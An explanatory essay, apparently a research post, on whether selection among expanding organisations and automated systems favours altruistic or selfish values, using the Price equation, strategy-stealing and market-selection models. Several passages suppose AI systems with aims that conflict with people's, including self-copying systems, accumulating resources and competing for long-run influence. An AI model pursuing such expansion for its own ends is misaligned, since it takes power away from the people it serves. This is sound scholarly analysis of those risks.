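# Will institutions and automated systems built for expansion become more selfish or more altruistic over time?

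## What does the question mean, and how could values change under competition?

A charity that hands out malaria nets may try to double in size so that it can protect more children. A manufacturing firm may try to do the same because its managers want more resources to command, higher pay and more senior posts to promote people into. The two look much alike from outside, since both raise money, hire, defend their position and look for the next chance to grow. If organisations like these, or automated systems acting in their place, come to control most of what happens in the future, it will matter which kind has more influence. Competition might favour those that aim to help others, those that look after themselves, or neither in particular.

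The charity's growth is *instrumental expansion*, growth because resources or influence serve some further aim. The firm's is *expansion for its own sake*: growth itself is what the firm values. An organisation has no mind in which to hold values, so the word has to mean the aims that its decisions in fact serve, whatever its founders wrote in the charter. (The managers may want size for the sake of pay and status, in which case growth is instrumental for them. The firm's decisions still serve no aim beyond size.)

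A separate distinction concerns an agent's final aims, which it pursues for their own sake. *Altruistic values* are final aims that concern the good of others, whoever they are. *Selfish values* are final aims that concern the holder's own survival, comfort, power or copies. Instrumental expansion can serve either. For example, a ruler who builds up an army to live in safety is expanding instrumentally, for selfish ends.

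Selfish values are also easy to confuse with selfish-looking conduct. A foundation that refuses to spend, invests everything and competes hard for donors may be doing so to help more people in a century than it could today. Biologists use the word "altruism" for conduct. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) describes altruistic behaviour as an individual's sacrifice of some or all of its own reproductive success to improve that of its social partners. By that standard, the foundation is not altruistic until it starts to spend. Findings about how biological altruism evolves therefore concern conduct, and applying them to values requires a further argument.

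### Two stories of a good future

Paul Christiano, now known for his work on AI alignment, posed roughly this question in *Why might the future be good?* (2013), a post on the blog Rational Altruist. He distinguished two reasons people give for expecting the far future to go well. One is that future people will want the best for themselves, their lives will have moral worth, and their bargaining with each other will produce a world that is good to live in. The other is that some future people will have altruistic values and deliberately use their influence to make the world good.

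The stories imply different priorities today. Someone who believes in the bargaining will want effective governments, efficient markets and a smoothly running society. Someone who counts on the altruists will care more about what future people value and how much influence the altruists among them hold. That influence matters a great deal on Christiano's view, because he suspects that altruistic preferences would account for most of the value in the world even if they controlled only 1% of the resources. He argues that self-interested people have little reason to create as many new people as they could support, or to ensure that future minds enjoy their lives, and he can imagine almost all resources going to automation that experiences nothing. His argument assumes that a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good, and he grants that it may fail for anyone who thinks that productive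 people are valuable as such.

The view he opposes is that the world is falling towards a "Darwinian attractor of cutthroat competition and vanishing empathy". As he reconstructs the argument, evolution made humans self-interested, and altruism exists only because faking it convincingly is too hard. On this view, ordinary morality constrains organisations and automated systems less than it constrains people, and further evolution will leave them with only self-interest and skilful manipulation. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (Yudkowsky, 2007) quotes and disputes a similar prediction by Perry Metzger, that evolution will not stop and nature's bloody competition will simply move to the next level.

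Christiano thinks this picture is essentially mistaken, and his median expectation is that the future will be much more altruistic than the present. He claims that selection among systems able to expand as a means to other goals would not favor some values over others (the neutrality claim), and that it would instead reward patience. Both claims, like Metzger's, are about selection, so it helps to define selection exactly and to identify what else can change the values in a population.

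### The Price equation

George Price, who had been a chemist on the Manhattan Project before he took up evolutionary theory in London, supplied one in the early 1970s. He meant it to cover selection in general and not only the selection of genes, as a passage that Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, quotes from him makes plain. Applied to altruism among organisations, it comes to this in words:

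change in average altruism = selection (do the altruists gain share?) + transmission (do their successors keep the values?)

*Selection* is change in the make-up of a population because some members grow or survive more than others. Transmission covers all other change. Give each organisation *i* a share qᵢ of all influence and an altruism score zᵢ, which can be read as the fraction of its resources that will eventually go to the good of others. After some period, qᵢ′ is the share that organisation *i* and its successors hold, and zᵢ′ is the average score of those successors. Frank warns that the labels always refer to the ancestors. A branch office that has dropped its founders' ideals still counts in the founders' line, and the loss lowers zᵢ′.

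The average score is Σqᵢzᵢ before and Σqᵢ′zᵢ′ after. Subtract one from the other, add and take away Σqᵢ′zᵢ, and the change falls into two parts:

Δz̄ = Σ(qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σqᵢ′(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

Biologists more often write the same thing with a fitness wᵢ = qᵢ′/qᵢ, the factor by which a line's share has grown or shrunk:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The covariance is positive when the more altruistic organisations gain share and negative when they lose it. Fitness is relative, so an organisation gains no share from good works that help all its competitors as much as itself. Yudkowsky gives the example of a gene that saves its whole species from extinction but becomes no more common, because every rival benefits equally.

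An example with invented numbers illustrates the two terms. A charity and a firm each start with half of all influence. The charity scores 1 on altruism and the firm 0, so the average is 0.50. The charity's influence then grows by a factor of 1.1 and the firm's by 1.2, and the people who take over the charity score 0.9 where their predecessors scored 1. The charity now holds 1.1/2.3 of all influence, or 47.8%, and average altruism is 0.478 × 0.9, about 0.43. Selection accounts for about 0.022 of the fall, since the charity's share dropped by that much and its original score was 1. Transmission accounts for about 0.048, more than twice as much, because the charity held 0.478 of the influence and its score fell by a tenth.

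If we swap the growth rates so that the charity outgrows the firm, the average still falls, to 0.47. Selection now raises the average by 0.022, but transmission lowers it by 0.052.

All this is bookkeeping, and critics of the equation have complained about that. Van Veelen and colleagues, whom both Frank and Gardner answer, likened it to the footballer's advice that the way to win is to score more goals than the other side. Frank agrees that the equation is a tautology, and as far as he knows he was the first to call it one, but he replies that mathematics is full of restatements that are useful because they reveal hidden relations. Gardner replies that a child learning football does need to be told what winning consists of. The critics are right about prediction, because nobody can work out from the equation whether altruists grow more slowly than egoists, or for how long. If the charity's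 handicap in growth lasted for ten periods and its successors copied its values perfectly, average altruism would fall from 0.50 to about 0.30. If the charity and the firm instead grew equally fast and each set of successors kept nine tenths of the previous score, it would fall to about 0.17 over the same ten periods. Both results assume that the rates hold steady throughout, which does not follow from the equation and would need evidence in real cases.

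The equation makes it harder to argue loosely. Price showed that the selection term equals the variance in the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness on the trait. Here, the slope is how much faster a lineage grows for each extra point of altruism. The neutrality claim is that this slope is zero for a certain class of systems. Even if that is correct, average altruism could still collapse through the transmission term. If every competitor has the same values, the variance is zero, so selection can't change average altruism whatever the slope.

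Gardner adds that any claim about selection has to specify a unit, an arena, a character and a target. Here the character is the altruism score and the target is growth in influence, but the unit might be a person, an organisation or a single AI system, and the arena might be one charitable sector or the whole economy. The answer can depend on which unit and arena are chosen. For example, charities as a group might lose influence to firms while the most altruistic charities gain influence relative to other charities.

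### Why transmission cannot be left out

Geneticists can usually drop the transmission term. Cells copy DNA faithfully, and mutations arise regardless of whether they are useful, so offspring do not differ from their parents in any consistent direction. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, argues that researchers cannot assume the same of culture, because people learn with biases, forget things and have purposes.

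He illustrates the point with simulated populations of 1,000 singers, run for 20 generations, in which each newcomer learns from five members of the previous generation. The trait is how unpredictable a song is. In the first version, singers with simpler songs attract more learners, so selection makes songs simpler. In the second, learners choose their teachers at random but forget a few of the surprising turns and replace them with more obvious ones, so songs get simpler without selection. In the third, singers with complicated songs attract the most learners, so selection favours complexity, but the forgetting is strong enough that songs still get simpler. The curves for the three versions look almost identical.

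Suppose a historian found that charities had grown less altruistic over a century. Ruthless charities might have displaced kind ones, or each charity might have drifted, with competition playing no part or even pushing the other way. Christiano describes one way the drift could happen. A foundation can extend its influence only by hiring, the new staff shape what it does, and over time its working values move back towards those of the pool it hires from. *Value drift* is unintended change of this sort as a system grows, hires, copies itself or is replaced. *Fidelity* is how closely the values of successors, copies or new staff match those of the system that made or hired them. If 1 is a perfect match, a score of 0.9 is a small loss of fidelity.

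Copying fidelity also limits what selection can do. Yudkowsky points out that corporations compete, sometimes spin off new firms and sometimes die, but hardly evolve, because the new firms resemble their parents too little. If a firm's great-great-grandchildren are not much like it, selection can accumulate over at most about four generations. DNA is copied with roughly one error per hundred million bases per generation, so it preserves small advantages for millions of generations. Bankruptcy removes incompetent firms, but Yudkowsky argues that human designers supply nearly all of a firm's complex features. This counts against Metzger's prediction, at least for firms.

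This objection is weaker against a simple shift in the shares of altruistic and selfish organisations. A reader commented on Yudkowsky's essay that selection can have dramatic results without building anything complicated, since a type that is already present but rare can take over just by spreading faster. That seems right here, because both types of organisation already exist and a difference in growth between them is enough to change the mix. But the difference has to persist, and it can do so only as long as successors keep resembling their predecessors.

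### Growth, survival, conversion and conquest

Faster growth is only one way for a value to gain influence. A cautious organisation that never grows will gain share if its rivals go bankrupt. An organisation can also be converted to another's aims while keeping its money and staff, or a rival can seize what it has. The table continues the illustrative example, and each case starts from an average of 0.50.

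| What happens | Selection | Transmission | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity grows by 1.1, firm by 1.2; charity's successors score 0.9 | −0.022 | −0.048 | 0.43 |
| The same with the growth rates swapped | +0.022 | −0.052 | 0.47 |
| Charity grows by 1.1, firm by 1.2; charity adopts the firm's aims | −0.022 | −0.478 | 0 |
| Firm seizes everything the charity has | −0.500 | 0 | 0 |

Conversion and conquest lead to the same result through different processes. How the change divides between the selection and transmission columns depends partly on who counts as whose descendant. Nettle treats everyone a singer influences as that singer's offspring. Under his rule, a firm that converts a charity gains a descendant, which moves most of the loss from the transmission column to the selection column without changing the total.

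In the comments on Christiano's *Why might the future be good?*, a reader asked why far-sighted systems should win against competitors that do not reason about the future at all. Christiano answered that such a competitor looks weak in the long run and could win only through some irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else. His optimism about the long run therefore depends on no such conquest happening first. In the last row of the table, the charity's line has a share of zero, and no later growth advantage could bring it back.

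## Why might selection ignore what an expanding system values?

Selection may be neutral between altruism and selfishness because an altruist can compete for resources first and help others later. *Why might the future be good?* gives the example of one person who wants to fill the universe with happy people and another who wants to fill it with copies of himself. It might seem that the first would be busy making people happy while the second spread everywhere. Christiano, who casts himself as the first person, says he would gather resources just as his competitor does, or join with others to stop the competitor's expansion. Either way, he would keep a reasonable share of resources to spend later on a world he considers valuable.

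The reasoning behind the example goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who cares how the future goes, for whatever reason, can do more about it by surviving and by controlling more resources.
2. Someone who plans well over a long period will therefore gather and defend resources first, and spend them on final aims later.
3. Until the spending starts, competitors with different final aims act alike.
4. Growth and survival depend on what a competitor does and on its circumstances. Its reasons for acting make no further difference.
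5. So until the spending starts, competitors in similar circumstances grow equally fast, whatever their final aims.

Living things are plainly built to look after themselves and their offspring, which seems to refute the idea that selection might ignore values. Christiano replies that wants and growth are tightly linked in animals because animals pursue goals close in time and space, rather than working backwards from a distant outcome they want. Evolution could therefore make them multiply only by giving them drives that lead to multiplying when followed short-sightedly. An animal with a weak appetite for food or mates leaves fewer young, because it has no long-range plan to make up for the missing appetite.

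From casual observation, he sees something similar in human organisations. Those that value expansion, or one of its immediate consequences, expand aggressively, while others find it much harder to expand for instrumental reasons without compromising their values. So he grants that selection has favoured some values over others until now. The claim that selection is neutral between values applies only to systems that can expand because they see that expansion is useful, which he hopes people will one day build.

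### What neutrality means in the Price equation

The argument above gives a reason to expect no correlation between altruism and growth, and therefore a selection term of zero. An example shows how long that reason applies.

A foundation wants to relieve poverty, and a rival fund wants luxury for its owner. Each starts with $100 million, reinvests everything and grows by a factor of 1.2 in each period, reaching about $619 million after ten periods. The foundation scores 1 on altruism and the fund scores 0, but each always holds half of the total, so the selection term is zero in every period. In the eleventh period each spends half of its money, the foundation on medicine for strangers and the fund on palaces, and their shares remain equal.

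If the fund's owner is instead an automated system whose goal is to make as many copies of itself as possible, and those copies earn money, its spending is also an investment. It keeps growing by a factor of 1.2, while the foundation, which gives away half its money, shrinks to 0.6 times its size. The foundation's share falls from a half to a third in a single period, giving a selection term of −0.167. Delaying the spending kept their growth equal for ten periods, but the outcome after that depends on whether there is still anything to compete for and whether the foundation can keep what it has.

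Christiano's claim that altruists grow as fast as egoists also makes sense only if growth means expected growth, averaged over the outcomes that might have happened. A charity might lose everything in a bad investment, and in that one history altruism and growth would be negatively correlated. Gardner notes that biologists often remove such accidents by defining fitness as this kind of average. With thousands of competitors, luck mostly cancels out, but with two or three, luck could decide whether altruists or egoists prevail, however neutral selection is.

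Neutrality in Christiano's sense means that values make no difference to growth, which is in one respect a stronger claim than a zero selection term. Suppose three organisations of equal size score 0, 0.5 and 1 on altruism, and the middle one grows faster while the other two grow at the same rate. The covariance between altruism and growth is zero and average altruism stays at 0.5, but the moderate organisation gains share from both extremes. Neutrality rules this out too, because growth here depends on values.

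If that is right, competition will not make the world more altruistic. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, a critique of Christiano's essay, models the argument with the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that belongs to group *i*, fᵢ is the rate at which the group spreads, and f̄ is the average rate for the whole population. A group that spreads at the average rate keeps its share. Under strict neutrality every group spreads at that rate, so altruists who start with 1% of all influence still have 1% a thousand years later. Neutrality would equally preserve the influence of the groups that worry Crawford, such as religious and political fanatics who also care a great deal about the distant future. Neutrality alone therefore doesn't support Christiano's forecast of a much more altruistic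 future, which depends on his further claim that selection rewards patience.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

An altruist may have a reason to expand without being able to do it as well as anyone else. Christiano later named an assumption of equal ability after an argument that the mathematician John Nash devised in the 1940s for the board game Hex.

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) illustrates Nash's argument. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could put a cross anywhere, ignore it, and then follow that strategy as if she were the second player. If the strategy required the square where the ignored cross already stands, she could play anywhere else and ignore that new cross instead. An extra cross never hurts a player in this game, so she would win too. The players cannot both win, so the second player has no such strategy.

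The proof works only if the game is symmetrical, meaning both sides have the same moves with the same results, and if an extra move never hurts. It fails for chess because a player sometimes has to make a move that ruins her position. It also fails for modern Go because the second player usually receives compensation points, so the two sides don't start level. Even where the proof works, it shows only who cannot have a winning strategy and doesn't identify good moves.

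Competition for influence involves many parties acting at the same time. For that case, Christiano relied on a result by Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher. In *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, she considers *n* players who each choose an action and then divide a total of 1, with no share below zero. The shares may depend on everyone's actions and on a fact about the world that nobody knows in advance. The game is symmetric, meaning that players who swap actions also swap shares.

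Taylor proves that, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the total in expectation, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. If k = 100, for example, a coalition with 99% of the players can split into 99 groups, each as large as the group of outsiders, and have every group choose its actions the way the outsiders choose theirs. By symmetry, all 100 groups then have the same expected share, so the outsiders can expect no more than 1% of the total.

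This result is modest, as a reader noted and Taylor agreed. A coalition can secure its proportional share but no more, and even that holds only at the thresholds of a half, two thirds, three quarters and so on. The same reader pointed out that in some games a coalition of almost two thirds cannot secure more than half. The coalition must also know how the outsiders make their choices. A strategy for gaining resources usually depends on one's position, so copying it means adapting it to a different position, and Taylor says it is not obvious how to do that.

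The guarantee covers only majorities, which matters more for the neutrality claim. Taylor also constructs a symmetric game in which any majority coalition can take nearly everything. The players choose among k actions, and those who pick the most popular action split the total. The majority agrees on a random action, which outsiders have to guess. With a thousand actions, outsiders who make up 49% of the players can expect at most a thousandth of the total. Taylor's theorem therefore doesn't protect a small minority, such as altruists who hold only 1% of resources. Christiano says an altruist might join with others to stop a rival's expansion, and egoists could do the same to altruists.

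*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano 2019) applies the idea to a world in which people share power with AI systems whose aims conflict with theirs. The assumption is that agents with good values can copy any competitor's strategy and so suffer no inherent disadvantage. If the assumption holds, people whose AI systems do what they want should end up with a share of influence over the long-run future that is about equal to their starting share of all resources. For example, if they start with 99% of the resources, they should end up with about 99% of the influence.

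Christiano's argument depends on several conditions. The contest must be at least roughly symmetric with respect to power, so that equal resources give equal prospects. The AI systems that serve people must be as capable as those that do not. People must also be able to gain flexible influence that they can use later, because they do not yet know what they will want in the long run. A reader objected that an AI system with a definite goal pursues that goal rather than influence in general, so nobody else can literally reuse its plan. Christiano replied that he assumes a good plan for a particular long-term goal can be translated into a plan for gaining flexible influence. He also counts only people's long-term preferences. People who care less about the long term than their competitors do start with a smaller share of long-term influence, which he regards as a one-time loss that does not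 change the later contest.

He offers this as an approximation and goes through eleven ways it could fail. Some readers accept most of his list and conclude that the assumption is false. If it is true, good values carry no disadvantage. That is much of what the neutrality claim needs, but neutrality also requires that good values carry no advantage. An altruist may also refuse to use an available strategy because it involves lying or killing.

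### The Eudaimonians and the locusts

Space colonisation is a cleaner test because the rival there can be an agent that wants only to expand. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) describes a wave of colonisation moving outward from star to star. Seeds land at "oases" around stars, grow into colonies and launch new seeds towards oases further out. If nobody can enforce property rights in unsettled oases, only colonists who maintain the highest average speed they can will stay near the front. Hanson, an economist, therefore thought one could predict how frontier colonists would behave without knowing what advanced civilisations want. The paper's title refers to part of this prediction, that colonists might use up most of what they reach just to travel faster.

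Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, proposed a thought experiment in 2012. Two advanced civilisations live near each other in an otherwise empty universe and begin colonising it at about the same time. The Eudaimonians like to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives. The locusts care only about expanding as fast as possible, and they produce much less welfare, or even misery. If the locusts were bound to capture almost everything, altruists could do little about the future. If the two civilisations split the universe evenly and wasted nothing, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had it all.

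Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive. They can expand at nearly the maximum speed until they arrive at the most distant galaxies they can reach, and only then turn their resources to making people happy. Their only handicap is that their probes have to carry the instructions for making people happy.

Shulman tries to estimate how much that would slow them down. A probe that builds copies of itself at each stop needs an AI system to guide it, astronomical records to navigate by and a vast store of technical knowledge, which might come to many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions for what to do afterwards might add one part in a billion to that. The probe could even carry just an instruction to obey orders that arrive later, with no description of a happy life. The data are also a small part of the probe, which needs manufacturing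 equipment and protection against impacts, so he guesses that the instructions would slow travel by about a trillionth. The Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light-years behind the locusts over a distance of 10 billion light-years. Variation in the distances between stars and chance collisions with meteorites would matter far more.

These figures are guesses, but the argument holds even if they contain large errors. If the true slowdown were a million times greater, the Eudaimonians would be 10,000 light-years behind after 10 billion, about a tenth of the width of our galaxy.

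The argument depends on the universe being finite for practical purposes. Shulman thinks any speed penalty would be too much in an endless universe full of unclaimed resources. After a trillion trillion light-years of travel, a lag of one part in a trillion amounts to a trillion light-years. The faster probes would long since have surrounded the slower ones and gone on to take virtually everything, though they might leave the Eudaimonians a sphere billions of light-years across. In our universe, space is expanding, so probes can only ever reach galaxies within some billions of light-years. Such a small difference in speed can't add up to much over that distance.

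The same reasoning applies to any small disadvantage. Suppose altruists and egoists start with equal shares, and the altruists' growth factor is 0.1% lower in every generation (an illustrative figure). The altruists' share falls to 49.75% after ten generations, 27% after a thousand, and less than 0.01% after ten thousand. The number of generations therefore matters as much as the size of the disadvantage. *Space races*, a paper on how fast a civilisation could settle the universe, notes that Hanson's colonists make short hops and so pass through many generations, which gives evolutionary pressure plenty of time to act. An earlier model by the same researchers covered long-range colonisation, which takes only a few generations.

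Keeping an equal share does not prevent waste. Shulman expects the Eudaimonians to join in burning resources for speed early on, whenever that increases the total they will eventually turn into happy lives. The incentive weakens as the universe fills up, because a faster probe has fewer places left to claim. The Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn the last oases they reach. Locusts stranded behind the frontier would keep trying to catch up, and might, for example, dismantle whole solar systems to build rockets with a one in ten trillion chance of succeeding.

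Hanson largely agreed in the comments. He wrote that a group that controls a large part of the initial frontier can control a large part of the resources that nobody has burned, provided that it first competes as aggressively as everyone else and starts to use its oases only once they are too far behind the frontier to affect the race. But this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Hanson also pointed him to his own paper on when to stop and settle, apparently *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008). In it, he argues that the mix of "personalities" among our descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate their behaviour.

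Another reader doubted that the Eudaimonians could keep their gains. If attackers can seize an oasis behind the frontier, its owners may have to put everything into weapons and never produce any happiness. Shulman thought the distances between stars would make defence easier. He conceded that the threat might rule out very slow plans, such as drawing energy from a star system over trillions of years to exploit colder temperatures. But the owners could still use their resources quickly. The reader also asked about mutants that drop the instructions and travel faster. Here Shulman relies on error correction, which makes substantial mutation far rarer in digital records than in living things.

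I think Shulman's argument works given its assumptions, but those assumptions favor its conclusion. It assumes that the Eudaimonians' values require only a few extra lines of data.

Unlike most competitors on Earth, they have no donors to satisfy, staff to recruit or people to help along the way, and they start out as the locusts' equals.

### What the neutrality claim needs

Taken together, these arguments support neutrality only where five conditions hold at least approximately:

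1. *Competitors plan over long periods, and planning costs them little.* Wei Dai, who questioned Christiano in the comments on *Why might the future be good?*, worried that systems which reason from stable long-term values might be too inefficient to survive against other designs, even if they could survive with no competitors. Christiano put the chance that people will handle the transition to such systems well at above 50%, but not as high as 90%.

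2. *They pass on their values faithfully.* Otherwise average altruism can fall with no help from selection, like the complexity of the songs in Nettle's simulation. Poor fidelity can also make selection itself less neutral. An organisation that cares what its future staff will do with its money has a reason to hire slowly, and one that only wants to be large does not.

3. *They can put off spending without defeating their aims, and can defend what they save.* A fund for people who may be born in a thousand years can wait. A charity for people who are dying this year cannot, and it will grow more slowly than a rival that reinvests everything.

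4. *Altruists have access to the same strategies as everyone else, at the same cost.* This is where the strategy-stealing assumption comes in. A minority also needs some assurance that the majority will not combine against it.

5. *Wanting growth for its own sake brings no advantage.* An agent that wants growth needs no argument to persuade it to keep growing, and it never has to decide when to stop. In Shulman's race this is worth almost nothing, because the Eudaimonians settle both questions before they launch. The trustees of a charity have to settle them again every year, while donors and beneficiaries ask why the money is still in the bank.

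## Does selection reward patience, and are patient agents altruistic?

Christiano expects altruists to gain influence, not just keep their present share, because he thinks selection favours *patience*. Patient agents give distant outcomes nearly as much weight as near ones. If selection works efficiently, he thinks, influence in a thousand years will belong to those who care now about what the world will be like then.

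He gives examples from finance, demography and government. Investors who are in no hurry to spend will eventually accumulate much of the wealth. People who care about the future may have more children to influence it, so later generations will contain more of their descendants. And people who care about government a century from now will use their political influence to shape it, while others use theirs up on winning today's disputes. Desires concerned only with one's own near future would slowly come to have less influence on the world.

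The investor example is the strongest, because money can be saved and earns a return. The demographic example works only if children share their parents' concern for the future, and Christiano himself describes human children as very lossy copies of their parents. Political influence is hard to store, because a party that gives up this year's election for the sake of the next century may find that the winners have changed the rules. Christiano grants that something might disrupt the process, perhaps permanently, but he still considers it one of the firmest predictions anyone can make about the far future.

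### How patient savers come to own the capital

Suppose two people own all the wealth and earn the same return on it. Both have logarithmic utility, so doubling their spending adds the same satisfaction whether they are rich or poor. They each spend a fixed fraction of their wealth every year, and the fraction they keep equals their discount factor β, the weight they give to next year's satisfaction relative to this year's. For illustration, suppose the patient one keeps 99% and the other keeps 97%.

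Each year, the ratio of the patient saver's wealth to the other's rises by a factor of 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02. The return doesn't matter, because it multiplies both fortunes equally. If the patient saver starts with 1% of all wealth, the other has 99 times as much, and the time they take to draw level is

t = ln 99 / ln(0.99/0.97) ≈ 225 years

After a century the patient saver has only about 7%, but after 450 years she has 99%. Christiano describes patient investors as earning higher returns, but the saver in this example doesn't need them, because she gets ahead by spending less.

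Over 225 years the money passes through about nine generations, and its owners have to stay patient. In each 25-year generation, patient wealth grows by a factor *w* of about 1.67 relative to the rest. If a fraction *m* of it then goes to heirs who save no more than anyone else, the patient share of all wealth settles at ((1 − m)w − 1)/(w − 1). With a loss of a tenth per generation, that share is about 75%. If the loss is more than about 40%, patience dies out even though selection favours it throughout.

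Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that a society of people with unequal patience would end up divided into two classes, with the thrifty on top and everyone else at subsistence. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, formalized this in a model where the most patient household ends up with all the capital and the others live on their wages.

The interest rate explains why only the most patient households end up holding capital. A household adds to its wealth when β(1 + r) is above 1 and runs its wealth down when β(1 + r) is below 1, where β is its discount factor and r is the interest rate. As patient households save, capital becomes plentiful and the return on it falls until β(1 + r) equals 1 for the most patient household. If that household's discount factor is 0.99, the interest rate settles at about 1%. A household with a discount factor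 of 0.97 would need about 3.1% to maintain its wealth, so it spends until nothing is left. The economist Hayashi points out that if the interest rate never fell, the standard model of saving would split households into those whose wealth dwindles to nothing or to subsistence level and those whose wealth grows without limit. He is uneasy with this implication.

Changes to the model can stop the most patient from owning everything. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin (2025) add a stream of newcomers who arrive with no wealth and whom existing households ignore when they plan. In the long run, the most patient may then own all the capital, as in Ramsey's conjecture, or less patient people may hold some of it too. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital moves the economy towards shared ownership. Since governments nearly everywhere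 borrow and tax wages, complete ownership by the most patient looks more like a limiting case than a forecast. It is more plausible that people who save more have a long-run advantage.

### When patience loses to good judgement

Savers also have to decide where to put their money, and a patient person can decide badly. The Cornell economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley coined the name "market selection hypothesis" for the idea that markets move resources towards rational decision-makers. Their 2006 paper, *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that an investor's discount factor and beliefs alone determine whether she survives in an economy with complete markets, where people can buy a claim that pays out in any possible future state of the world.

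Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, give the result a simple form for a world in which chance works like repeated tosses of the same coin. Investor *i* has a survival index

sᵢ = log βᵢ − Σ ρₛ log(ρₛ/ρᵢₛ)

where ρₛ is the true probability of outcome *s* and ρᵢₛ is the probability that she gives it. The sum measures how wrong she is, and it equals zero only if she is right about every outcome. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning that her consumption falls towards zero. Survival is a weak condition by comparison. Someone counts as a survivor even if she consumes a noticeable share of resources only at ever rarer moments.

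Suppose the two savers from the earlier example trade in this market. A fair coin is tossed each year, and people can buy claims that pay on heads or on tails. The impatient saver knows that the coin is fair, while the patient saver thinks it comes up heads 60% of the time. With logarithmic utility, each divides her savings between the two claims in proportion to her beliefs. The patient saver's wealth, relative to the impatient saver's, is therefore multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 after heads and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 after tails. After one head and one tail, her bets have multiplied her relative wealth by 0.96. Her thrift multiplies it by (0.99/0.97)², or 1.042, over the same two years, and 0.96 × 1.042 is almost exactly 1. An error of ten percentage points about the coin therefore cancels the advantage of her patience, and a larger error would shrink her share of wealth toward zero over time.

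Someone with a thousand-year plan who overestimates its chances can therefore lose to an impatient rival who knows the odds. Open-mindedness can also be a disadvantage. Blume and Easley find that among investors who learn from experience by Bayes' rule and have not ruled out the truth, the market favours those who started with fewer possibilities, so an investor who happened to be certain of the right answer from the start does better than one who carefully worked it out later.

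It is less obvious why nothing else about investors should matter, such as their taste for risk or what they want the money for. When markets are complete, people trade until no further exchange would benefit both sides. For any two investors, this implies

u₁′(c₁)/u₂′(c₂) = κ × (β₂/β₁)ᵗ × (p₂/p₁)

The left-hand side is the value of one more unit of consumption to investor 1, divided by its value to investor 2. On the right-hand side, κ is a constant that reflects what each began with, *t* is the time elapsed, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each gave in advance to the actual sequence of events. If investor 1 is less patient or a worse forecaster, the right-hand side grows without limit. An extra unit must then be worth more and more to her, which happens only if she consumes less and less. The shape of her utility function affects how fast her consumption falls, but not whether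 it falls.

"Consumption" in this argument can mean palaces or medicine for strangers, so the theorem supports the neutrality claim, at least among investors. But Blume and Easley assume that the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds, and they note that their conclusions may fail if the total grows too quickly. They also find that utility functions can affect who survives in the long run when markets are incomplete. Real markets are far from complete. For example, nobody can buy a claim that pays out if a particular country still exists in the year 2500, and the investors who would want one are those who care most about the distant future.

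### From patience to altruism

Even if patience always won, altruists would gain only to the extent that patient people are altruistic. Christiano thinks they more or less are. If we set aside what people want for themselves in the near term, he expects their remaining preferences to look much like the moral preferences they profess. He also expects people to disagree less about morality after reflection, and to bargain over their remaining disagreements. Judged by his own values, the result might be perhaps 10 times worse than if those values prevailed, but probably not 1,000 times worse. He admits that he bases this mostly on academics and intellectuals, who may not be typical.

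Agents with many other aims can be just as patient as altruists. The founder of a dynasty may want her family to be rich in five hundred years, and a nationalist may want his country to dominate the world for just as long. Their values aren't altruistic, because they care only about particular people. An automated system that wants as many copies of itself as possible has no reason to prefer a copy this year to a copy in a thousand years, and its values are selfish. All three would save as hard as the most far-sighted charity. Crawford rewrites Christiano's argument in terms of "longtermists", meaning people who care strongly about the future for any reason, because he thinks the claim would be much less plausible about altruists.

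Patience and altruism appear linked partly because people die. A person who cares only about her own comfort has little use for wealth in 2150, so almost anyone who saves for that date is doing so for somebody else. A company or a piece of software need not die of old age, so if it values its own survival or power, it has a selfish reason to be patient for as long as it expects to exist. Christiano limits his claim to preferences about "me" on a narrow view of personal identity, whereas a system that counts all its future copies as itself has a very broad view.

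By the Price equation, when growth depends on patience alone, selection raises average altruism only if more patient agents tend to be more altruistic at the start. In the illustrative population below, they do not.

| Group | Share of influence at the start | Share once patience has won |
|---|---|---|
| Impatient altruists, who help people alive today | 20% | 0% |
| Impatient egoists | 70% | 0% |
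| Patient altruists | 1% | 10% |
| Patient dynasts, nationalists and makers of copies | 9% | 90% |

Selection for patience cuts the share of influence held by altruists of both kinds from 21% to 10%, mostly by removing people who want to relieve suffering now. If the two patient groups swapped their starting shares, altruists would rise from 29% to 90%. The forecast therefore depends on how many patient people are altruists, and Christiano offers only impressions about that.

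### Patient fanatics

Crawford uses the replicator equation to work out what could happen if some of the patient are fanatics. If altruistic longtermists are the only people who care about the distant future, and always spread faster than everyone else, he proves that their share approaches 100%. He then adds a group of fanatics. The altruists begin with 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, the fanatics begin with 0.2% and spread at 1.8, and everybody else spreads at 1. His equation gives these shares:

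| Time step | Altruists | Fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 9.0% | 81.0% |
| 8 | 19.9% | 44.0% | 36.1% |
| 10 | 17.6% | 70.7% | 11.7% |
| 15 | 5.2% | 94.5% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 98.8% | 0.0% |

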